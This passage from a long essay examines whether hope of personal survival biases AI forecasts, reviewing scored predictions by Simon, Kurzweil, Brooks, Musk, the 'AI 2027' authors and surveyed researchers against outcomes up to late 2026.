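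Even then, LessWrong would be a poor place to test whether people put the singularity just before their own death. In 2011, 90% of the respondents were under 38, and only eleven were over 60.

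## How accurate past forecasts of advanced AI have been

If the hope of being saved by AI makes people expect advanced AI too soon, forecasters who have that hope should have a worse record than those who don't. More of their predicted dates should have passed without the event, or their predictions should have been too early by more years.

Forecast dates for AGI itself are a poor test of bias because, until AGI arrives, every date that has passed was too early, whoever chose it. Someone who said in 1970 that AGI would take fifteen years has been wrong since 1985, but nobody yet knows whether a forecast of a hundred years was wrong. A count of expired dates will therefore find only early errors. Forecasts of narrower milestones are more useful because AI has reached many of them, so we can see whether those forecasts were too early or too late.

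### Early misses without a hope of rescue

Some of the most famous early errors came from people who are not known to have hoped that AI would save them from death. In 1958 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Brooks (2019) quotes Simon's claim from the same year that intuition, insight and learning were "no longer exclusive possessions of human beings", since programmers could give them to any large, fast computer. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

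A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. When a computer first proved an important theorem depends on what counts as important and how much human help is allowed, but it had happened by November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

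Alan Turing's 1950 forecast was closer. He expected that in about fifty years, computers would be able to fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. Rodney Brooks, who attended Maes's talk, judges in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that ChatGPT and similar systems have gone well past this kind of test since late 2022, though not consistently.

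Kurzweil, who hopes for personal transcendence, predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1998, according to a comment on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). It happened a year earlier, in 1997.

| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: computers often pass for people in a short conversation | About 2000 | About 2022 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is world chess champion | 1968 | 1997 |
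| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1968 | 2026 at the latest |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Not by 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 1980s: a computer beats the chess champion | 1998 | 1997 |

Kurzweil had seen about thirty years of progress in computer chess that Simon had not, so his more accurate date does not make him the better forecaster. But Simon's errors show that people can predict dates that are far too early without wanting AI to keep them alive.

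Money is another possible cause. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. The executives needed to sell cars and impress investors. Eighteen of the predictions had deadlines that passed by the end of 2025, and in his judgement none of those came true, even late. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as self-driving if a remote operator sometimes gives it instructions, but many of the deadlines passed years before even that kind of service was widespread.

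Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast is still open. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected people to have the means to create it by 2023, which will prove correct if the methods available then turn out to be enough. AI has now proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years, so it is hard to call it less than superhuman in parts of mathematics. It is still well behind people at physical work. At the start of 2026, Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a home robot that could get around a cluttered house and cope with a single step. Vinge's window has four years left, and there is much better reason to take his forecast seriously in 2026 than there was in 2010.

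### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil has published far more dated predictions than most forecasters, and other people have checked many of them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years up to 2099. Stuart Armstrong, who had tested the Maes-Garreau law with Sotala, split the description of 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one from "true" to "false". In 2020 he did the same with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement.

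| Year described | Raters | True or weakly true | Could not decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | A second group, recruited through a volunteering website | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers' ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (the figures exceed 100% because of rounding). The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false. Armstrong noticed that Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality.

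Kurzweil scored his own predictions much higher. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book and judged 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. Three more were partly correct, two were about ten years off, and one was wrong, though he said he had meant it as a joke. He later claimed 127 successes out of 147 predictions since the 1990s, or 86%. His associate Peter Diamandis was still advertising that figure in 2026, in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. Luu checked a list of predictions that Diamandis had cited to support the 86% and scored it at 7%.

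Kurzweil's predictions have received scores of 94%, 86%, 42% and 7%, partly because the scorers count different things. Armstrong found 172 statements where Kurzweil found 108 predictions. If Kurzweil makes four claims that all depend on one technology, and the technology doesn't appear, one scorer may record a single error and another four. Splitting a prediction into separate claims can also add easy successes. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, although the second was not a bold prediction.

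Scorers also disagree about what ordinary words such as "common" mean. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional computer chips would be common in 2009, and he said afterwards that they were. IEEE Spectrum replied that these chips had only a few specialised uses, and cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. Kurzweil defended his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses, arguing that some existed and that he had not said they would be common. He complained that critics interpreted his words, and the current state of technology, too narrowly. Some commenters on Armstrong's results partly agreed with him, suggesting that volunteers might not know about the latest products or might read vague statements less charitably than their author would.

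The scorers differ in how they treat late predictions, and this difference matters most for judging whether Kurzweil's dates are too early. Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years of its deadline. That is reasonable for showing that he saw where technology was going, but it counts dates that were a few years too early as correct, and early dates are the error that hope is supposed to cause.

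Armstrong's scores have the opposite weakness, because they can barely detect a forecast that was too late. If Kurzweil predicted a device for 2019, volunteers would call the prediction true whether the device had arrived in 2018 or 2005. IEEE Spectrum found an example in a 2005 talk, in which Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. He later took this to mean that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, but people were already carrying such devices in 2005. A fair test for early bias would need the year each prediction came true, so that early and late errors could offset each other.

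The scores should also be compared with those of other forecasters, since predictions range from near certainties to wild guesses. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, which makes Kurzweil's 7% look ordinary for the profession. Luu attributes the futurists' errors to their methods, especially applying one big idea to every subject and never studying past mistakes. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's bold claims. These forecasters predicted different events, so the percentages are only a rough guide. They provide no evidence that Kurzweil, who is unusually open about wanting to live forever, was less accurate than other futurists.

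If Kurzweil's predictions were right but late, the size of the delay would matter for his later dates. Armstrong suggested two possibilities. Kurzweil might be about ten years too early, in which case his description of 2019 should fit 2029, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does, in which case it should fit 2039. Applied to his 1999 forecast of AGI by 2029, the first pattern gives 2039 and the second gives 2059:

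*1999 + 2 × 30 = 2059*

Neither correction is well supported. One commenter expected a mixture of right, early and wrong predictions rather than a constant delay. Some of the errors concerned people's habits more than technology. The predictions that most teaching and most meetings would be remote were false in 2019 and came true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

### One person, two kinds of date

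Kurzweil may differ from other people in ways besides hope, so comparing his forecasts with theirs cannot isolate the effect of hope. Comparing his own forecasts with one another avoids this problem. If hope affects his dates, it should most affect those for beating ageing, because his survival mainly depends on beating it.

TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes Kurzweil as still predicting AGI for 2029, the date he says he chose in 1999. In 2010, IEEE Spectrum described his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would be able to pass as human by 2029, which is firm evidence that he held to the date by then.

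Kurzweil has postponed his date for longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to human life every year. In a 2001 essay that Luu quotes, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year every year and would add more than a year "within ten years", which meant by 2011. By 2016 his date was 2029. In a talk reported in MIT's *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he said "roughly 2032", and Ynetnews reported the same date in 2026, when he was 78.

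His 2001 forecast that escape velocity would arrive in 2011 clearly failed. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which was thirteen years away, compared with ten in 2001. The later move to 2032 is much weaker evidence of failure, because he has also given a range of 2029 to 2035, and 2032 is in the middle of it.

His own figures for progress are more troubling than the slipping date. In 2001 he put the yearly gain at almost six months, and in 2024 he put it at about four. To reach twelve months on schedule, the gain would have to grow each year by about

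*(12 ÷ 6)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 7%* from 2001 to 2011

*(12 ÷ 4)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 15%* from 2024 to 2032

The newer forecast therefore requires progress to accelerate about twice as fast as the failed forecast did. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the first was about lifespans in general and the second about what research gives back to a person each year. The first figure was also too high. Luu found that American life expectancy was rising by only 0.2 years a year at the time, and by 0.1 in groups that were already long-lived. Starting from 0.2, the annual gain would have had to grow by 17% a year to reach a full year by 2011.

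Luu also noticed that Kurzweil departed from his usual method of plotting a trend over many years and extending the curve. A plot of life expectancy since 1950 would have been easy to make and would have shown roughly steady or slowing growth. Instead, Kurzweil chose a few figures that seemed to show growth speeding up from one century to the next. This is what one would expect from Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

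However, Kurzweil treated computers similarly. Luu describes how Kurzweil added one very old data point, from before silicon chips, to a chart of falling computer costs. The extra point bent the fitted curve so that progress seemed to be accelerating. Chip engineers at the time widely expected the recent period of faster progress to end, and lecturers were telling undergraduates so. A habit of reading the evidence optimistically in every subject looks more like confidence in a theory than a bias specific to immortality.

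Kurzweil was more cautious about cancer than others were. In 1998, a front-page story in The New York Times made extravagant claims for a new class of drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply. Kurzweil formally predicted only that these drugs would help to reduce cancer. Elsewhere in the book, a fictional interviewer from the future tells him that the drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he answers that he was not willing to predict that. IEEE Spectrum accuses him of having it both ways. Still, someone carried away by the wish to survive could easily have included the stronger claim in the formal predictions.

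### Personal benefit or hard biology

Kurzweil's date for AGI has lasted longer than his medical forecasts partly because nobody can test it yet. His thirty-year AGI forecast from 1999 cannot fail before 2029, while his ten-year medical forecast from 2001 had to be replaced in 2011 if he was to keep making it. This makes it harder to conclude that he forecasts AI well and medicine badly because he wants to live.

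Biology may also be harder to forecast than computing. A software company can release a program to millions of people in a day, but a treatment for ageing needs trials in people, and the only sure way to find out whether it adds twenty years to their lives is to wait. Someone with no wish to live past eighty could make the same mistake about longevity escape velocity by assuming that medicine would improve as quickly as computers.

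One way to test whether hope or the difficulty of forecasting biology explains Kurzweil's errors is to compare his forecasts about crops with those about human ageing. Both involve biology, but the crop forecasts should be better if hope is the cause, whereas both should be poor if biology is. His errors on subjects with no bearing on survival are also relevant. Some of his worst predictions were about virtual reality, and he also wrongly predicted intelligent roads and carbon nanotube chips by 2019. One commenter thought he had overestimated changes in both hardware and biology, and had done much better on software. If so, his forecasts were worse for physical things than for software, and the predictions that could save his life all concerned physical things.

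That commenter was giving an impression, and a proper test would be straightforward. Armstrong released the ratings for 2019, so a researcher could ask people who had not seen them to sort the 105 statements by subject and by how much each would help Kurzweil to survive. The difficulty is numbers. Suppose ten of the statements concern health and the raters judge nine of them false. If each had the overall 67% chance of being false, nine or more would be false about one time in nine anyway:

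*10 × 0.67⁹ × 0.33 + 0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.11*

Kurzweil's moving date doesn't fit Maes's observation well either. He first expected rescue in 2011, when he would be 63, long before he was likely to need it. His current date falls when he will be 84, which looks like "the nick of time", but only because he pushed the date back. A critic who saw only his current date could easily mistake a failed forecast for one fitted to his lifespan.

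### Errors in the other direction

Brooks, unlike Kurzweil, is known for doubting predictions of rapid progress. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He predicted that some events would happen *by* a certain year, and that many would happen *no earlier than* a certain year. He marked others "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050, so his forecasts do refer to his own lifespan, but to mark what he does not expect to live to see.

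In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He had predicted, for example, that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was still below 9%. He had also predicted that the next big thing in AI would appear between 2023 and 2027 and would come from research already published. Large language models fit both parts, but he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

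Brooks's scoring makes his record look better than it is. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks now thinks he was "wildly optimistic" about people on Mars, yet he expects to mark those predictions as not wrong. Kurzweil's scoring is also lenient about technology that arrives late.

Brooks is also strict about definitions when a technology arrives early. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, eight years ahead of his date. He did not count his prediction as wrong, because remote workers help the cars when they have trouble and passengers have fewer choices of where to stop than in an ordinary taxi.

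Eighteen months later, Brooks (2026) relaxed the rule in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He allowed services with remote helpers to count towards a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach fifty major cities before 2028. Waymo was in five in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so the change made no difference to that prediction. If he applied the same rule to his 2032 date and overlooked the limits on stopping places, he would have to mark it as eight years too pessimistic. Sceptics as well as enthusiasts can protect their dates by changing a definition, though sceptics would tighten it to protect a late date and enthusiasts would loosen it to protect an early one.

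The clearest cases of late dates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the probabilities that each group had given them:

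| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these had been four unrelated questions, the superforecasters' answers would imply that the chance of all four results was

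*0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003*

or about one in 32,000. The experts' figures give one in 500. The questions were closely related, though, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. It is fairer to treat them as one large surprise than as four. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also set their forecasts for most AI benchmarks in 2025 too low.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Forecasts of AI progress were too low, even though many people look forward to better AI, so wishful thinking fits the climate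 errors better than the AI ones, since most of these people presumably wanted cheap clean energy. The more consistent pattern is that software improved faster than people expected and physical technology improved more slowly. Brooks's forecasts about robots and Kurzweil's about medicine also fit this pattern. This favours the view that biology and machinery are hard to forecast, since a special hope of escaping death could explain only Kurzweil's errors.

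AI progress in mathematics has also surprised forecasters. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. The median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. One had already been solved, and OpenAI released a solution to another, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026.

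Some of that caution was about the delay before official recognition. The question requires the Clay institute to recognise the solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet. For the one problem solved earlier, recognition took seven years. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave 2% for 2027 because of this delay, and 40% for 2030. The panel could therefore have underestimated AI's mathematical ability and still be right about the official date. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter still, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In mid-2026, the median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

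Mayland gave a higher figure than the panel partly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or an exaggeration. OpenAI solved one about twenty months after Hassabis spoke, so his date was nearly right, although a rival got there first. Hassabis had an obvious commercial reason to name an early date, but anyone who dismissed his estimate for that reason would have made a less accurate forecast.

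These results make it difficult to use past errors to correct new forecasts. A reader in 2019 could have seen the predictions of Simon, the car executives and Kurzweil and decided to add many years to every AI forecast. That rule would have increased many of the errors in AI forecasts made from 2022 onwards. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was also almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. Kurzweil's poor score on eyeglasses and virtual reality may therefore be a weak guide to whether he is right about AGI.

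His date for AGI is three years away. If AGI means a machine that can pass as human in conversation, his date is likely to be right or even slightly late. If it means a machine that can do everything a person can, robots will have to improve very quickly for him to be right. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and experts gave 9%. Both figures look too low after the 2026 results in mathematics.

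In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when most of their panel would agree that AI could outperform nine in ten professionals on almost all the non-physical work of every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. Their median answer was 2050, well after Kurzweil's date of 2029, though they gave it before AI solved either of the Millennium problems. By Kurzweil's account, about 80% of attendees at a 1999 Stanford conference thought AGI would take at least a hundred years. If AGI arrives in 2050, Kurzweil's forecast will have been 21 years too early and theirs at least 49 years too late.

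## How forecasters revised their dates

Nobody can check most forecasts of AGI until it arrives, but many forecasters have given more than one date, and anyone can compare their revisions with what happened between forecasts. If hope makes people slow to give up a date, the effect should appear in these revisions.

### Reading a revision

Suppose a forecaster says in 2000 that AGI is 20 years away, and says the same in 2010 and in 2020. The predicted dates are 2020, 2030 and 2040. One way to measure the change is

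*slippage = change in the predicted date ÷ years between the forecasts*

Here the slippage is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. The predicted date has moved back a year for each year that passed, so the forecast puts AGI no closer than before. Kurzweil has not changed his date for AGI, so his slippage is 0. A figure above 1 means the predicted date is getting further away, and a negative figure means it has moved earlier.

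A slippage of 1 can be rational, even though it looks foolish. Someone who thinks that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited, should always put the median date 20 years away, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. Failed forecasts count against this person only slowly, since even a good forecaster has a 50% chance of seeing a median date pass without AGI. If the forecast made in 2020 also fails, that will be two failures, which happens to a good forecaster one time in four.

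Probabilities for a fixed date are easier to judge than medians. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) cites the rule that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and expects next year's news to move that figure to either 60% or 30%. The chance *q* of the higher figure must satisfy

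*0.6q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.4, so q = 1/3*

A forecaster who expects their probability estimate to rise, on average, should raise it today. Median arrival dates don't follow this rule, because they move later whenever a year passes without AGI. If a forecaster at the start of 2025 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving that year, and learned nothing except that it didn't, their new median would be their old 55th percentile.

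It also matters whether the old date had passed when the forecaster changed it. If it had, the forecaster had to choose a later one. A change made before then is voluntary and can go either way, so it is better evidence of how the forecaster responds to news. If hope distorts forecasts, someone who hopes for AGI should move the date earlier readily and later only reluctantly. But a long run of changes in one direction doesn't prove bias, because the news may have justified them.

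### Transhumanists and Elon Musk

Hans Moravec, who described how to upload a mind, expected in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that AI would match people in about 2010, when he would be 61. In *Robot* (1999), he expected robots to match people around 2040, when he would be 91. Part of the gap is because the first date was for the most expensive computers and the second was for robots. Still, he chose the later date before 2010 had passed, and he was unlikely to live to see it, which is the opposite of what Maes's observation would lead us to expect.

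Eliezer Yudkowsky now wants a global ban on superintelligence, but he once wanted it as soon as possible. In the early years of the Singularity Institute, which he co-founded in 2000, he said that he did not "project" when the singularity would occur but had a "target date". He would have liked it to happen in 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of achieving with a hundred million dollars a year, and the institute hoped to finish by about 2008. He would have been in his twenties on either date, so fear of dying first is very unlikely to have determined them. The dates came from what he wanted, but he presented them as targets rather than forecasts.

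Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and said, "I do not share his opinions." The cutoff suggests that he changed his mind before 2005, though he may have written the disclaimer after that year. He rejected his old reasoning as well as his old dates, having concluded that superintelligence would probably be a disaster unless people first learned to control it. He changed his views much more than Edson, who moved an event to heaven, or Russell's successors, who changed the year an event began.

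Elon Musk has predicted for years that advanced AI would arrive soon. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest person would probably arrive the following year, or within two years. By 2026 he was predicting AGI by the end of that year, a forecast that *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the "most aggressive public claim" among those it compares.

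The first two statements both point to about 2025, so Musk's date hardly slipped in almost four years. It then slipped by about a year as 2025 passed, which probably forced the change. He clearly postponed the date only once, less often than his reputation might suggest. It is hard to know how literally to take the dates, since in late 2025 he gave Grok 5, the next model from his company xAI, only about a 10% chance of achieving AGI.

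Money could explain the later dates, since Musk founded xAI in 2023 and was raising billions of dollars for it the next year. It explains the 2020 date less well, because he had no company like xAI then, although he was promoting Neuralink's brain implants as a way for people to keep up with AI. Musk has also issued many warnings about AI, and an early date draws attention to them. Hope of personal transcendence is the weakest explanation of the three. In 2022 he said that people should not try to live for a very long time because society would stagnate.

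### The authors of "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland have left a much fuller record of their forecasts. In April 2025 they and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, where both work, shows how each of them revised the year by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

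| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Not recorded |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

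The group estimated Kokotajlo's first two medians from the probability he gave for human-level AI by 2040. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians had moved earlier by a year and a half, and the last row comes from subtracting that shift.

The forecasters replaced each of these dates before it passed. During 2025 Kokotajlo's median moved later by about three and a half years, and newspapers treated this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". But his median had moved earlier by more than forty years between 2018 and 2022, and it began moving earlier again within months of the headline. Anyone who had followed only 2025 could have mistaken him for a prophet whose date was about to fail.

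The two men gave reasons for most of the changes. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 because Lifland and a colleague had convinced him that AI would reach high benchmark scores some time before it could do the real work. He suspected he found this persuasive partly because progress had slowed in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast later after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

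In 2021 Lifland put AGI at 2060, partly to correct for what he assumed was a bias towards early dates among people drawn to AI and AI safety. A year later he concluded that he had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks and moved his date to 2050. He doesn't remember exactly why he moved it from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but he thinks spending time around people with earlier dates contributed.

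In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier because AI was improving faster at programming. They track the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months and now thought four. He also lowered the length at which he expected AI to replace a company's programmers, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new rate, that second change alone brings the date closer by about

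*log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6 months*

The faster doubling rate came largely from measurements, but the lower requirement was a judgement about one impressive model, and a wish or a fear could easily influence such a judgement.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that AI doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed was itself doubling every five months, and that AI could replace them once it made them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19:

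*log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 ≈ 21 months*

This gives a date of about May 2028. If AI initially made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in one study he cites, the date would be about a year later. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which he estimated from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would be about six months earlier. He used five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

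Kokotajlo was encouraged that three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, but the same person had chosen the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They say that they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but that Lifland saw some results before setting his figures for programmers' speed.

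The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose date was the earliest in the group, had given such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, the group's estimates of the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

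The main reason was a report by METR, whose researchers spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. They estimated that its models' scores on a combined set of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was by now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. From these figures one gets the share that matters to the forecast:

*1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7*

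AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In the group's August model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues said the model had been wrong and listed possible causes without settling on one.

It is harder to say how far forecasters should have moved their dates. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be only 8%. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

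Kokotajlo shared the new forecast with the words "fear, grief and anger" (translated from the Chinese report). He and his colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and they think companies are not on course to make such an AI safe. An early date is bad news for them, so hope of rescue is a poor explanation for this revision. Concern for their reputation is a better one, since their best-known work has 2027 in its title and they announce in the November update that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". Still, they spent most of 2025 moving their forecasts away from 2027, just after becoming famous for that date.

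The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November updates but sees many of them as "people fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. If he is right about the delay, these forecasters were slow to accept evidence for an early date, which is the opposite of the bias that hope is supposed to cause.

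### Moving together

Many other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. FutureSearch charted fifteen of them, including Amodei and Hassabis, each of whom had given at least two dates for roughly the same kind of AI. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier, and several others moved theirs later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

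Wiblin (2026) describes the same swing on his podcast and asks whether it came from research results or from "vibes and mood". The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, made short timelines fashionable in early 2025, but by the end of the year timelines were longer than they had been before those models appeared. Forecasters should move together if they see the same news or if they copy one another, as Lifland suspects he did in 2024. Hope explains the pattern less well, because these forecasters' wish to live, or their fear of AI, presumably did not reverse twice in two years.

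### Researchers and expert panels

Most researchers who answer surveys have no public date to defend, and few have tied their reputations to AGI arriving soon, but their forecasts have still moved a great deal. Grace and colleagues report that the combined date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey (their first analysis of the 2022 answers gave 2059). By October 2023, about fifteen months later, it had moved up thirteen years to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months.

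The date for full automation of labour moved later, from 2136 to 2164, and then earlier, to 2116. Researchers from the new and old publication venues gave similar answers, so the 2023 survey's expansion from two venues to six does not explain the change. The question's wording cannot explain the earlier HLMI date either, because even the form that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both forms together in 2022.

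The respondents' views of particular tasks changed much less. Both surveys covered 32 of the same tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. A large change in a distant date may therefore reflect a small change in what people think AI can do, or just a change of mood. Researchers with no known stake in an early AGI can evidently move their dates by more than a decade in little over a year, so a revision of that size is not a sign of an unusually strong wish for AGI.

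These surveys asked mostly different people each time. Zhang and colleagues managed to match 49 researchers' answers from 2016 with their answers about three years later. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076:

*14 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 4.2*

This slippage is larger than Kokotajlo's in 2025, although with only 49 people it could easily be due to chance. Researchers who were new to the 2019 survey gave nearly the same date as the full 2016 sample, 2060 instead of 2058, but expected several narrower achievements much sooner. For example, the date for an AI to write a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. The 49 were not in the position of a prophet's followers revising a failed prophecy, because no deadline of theirs had passed and nobody had reason to expect one to.

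The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice about AI's impact rather than its arrival date. They predicted where AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

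Specialists who published their own odds revised them more over a similar period. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of AI doing all AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and warned that these guesses were unstable.

### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, publicly revised his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. After watching AI's progress in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, he came to think that AI would make similar progress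 in much of AI research.

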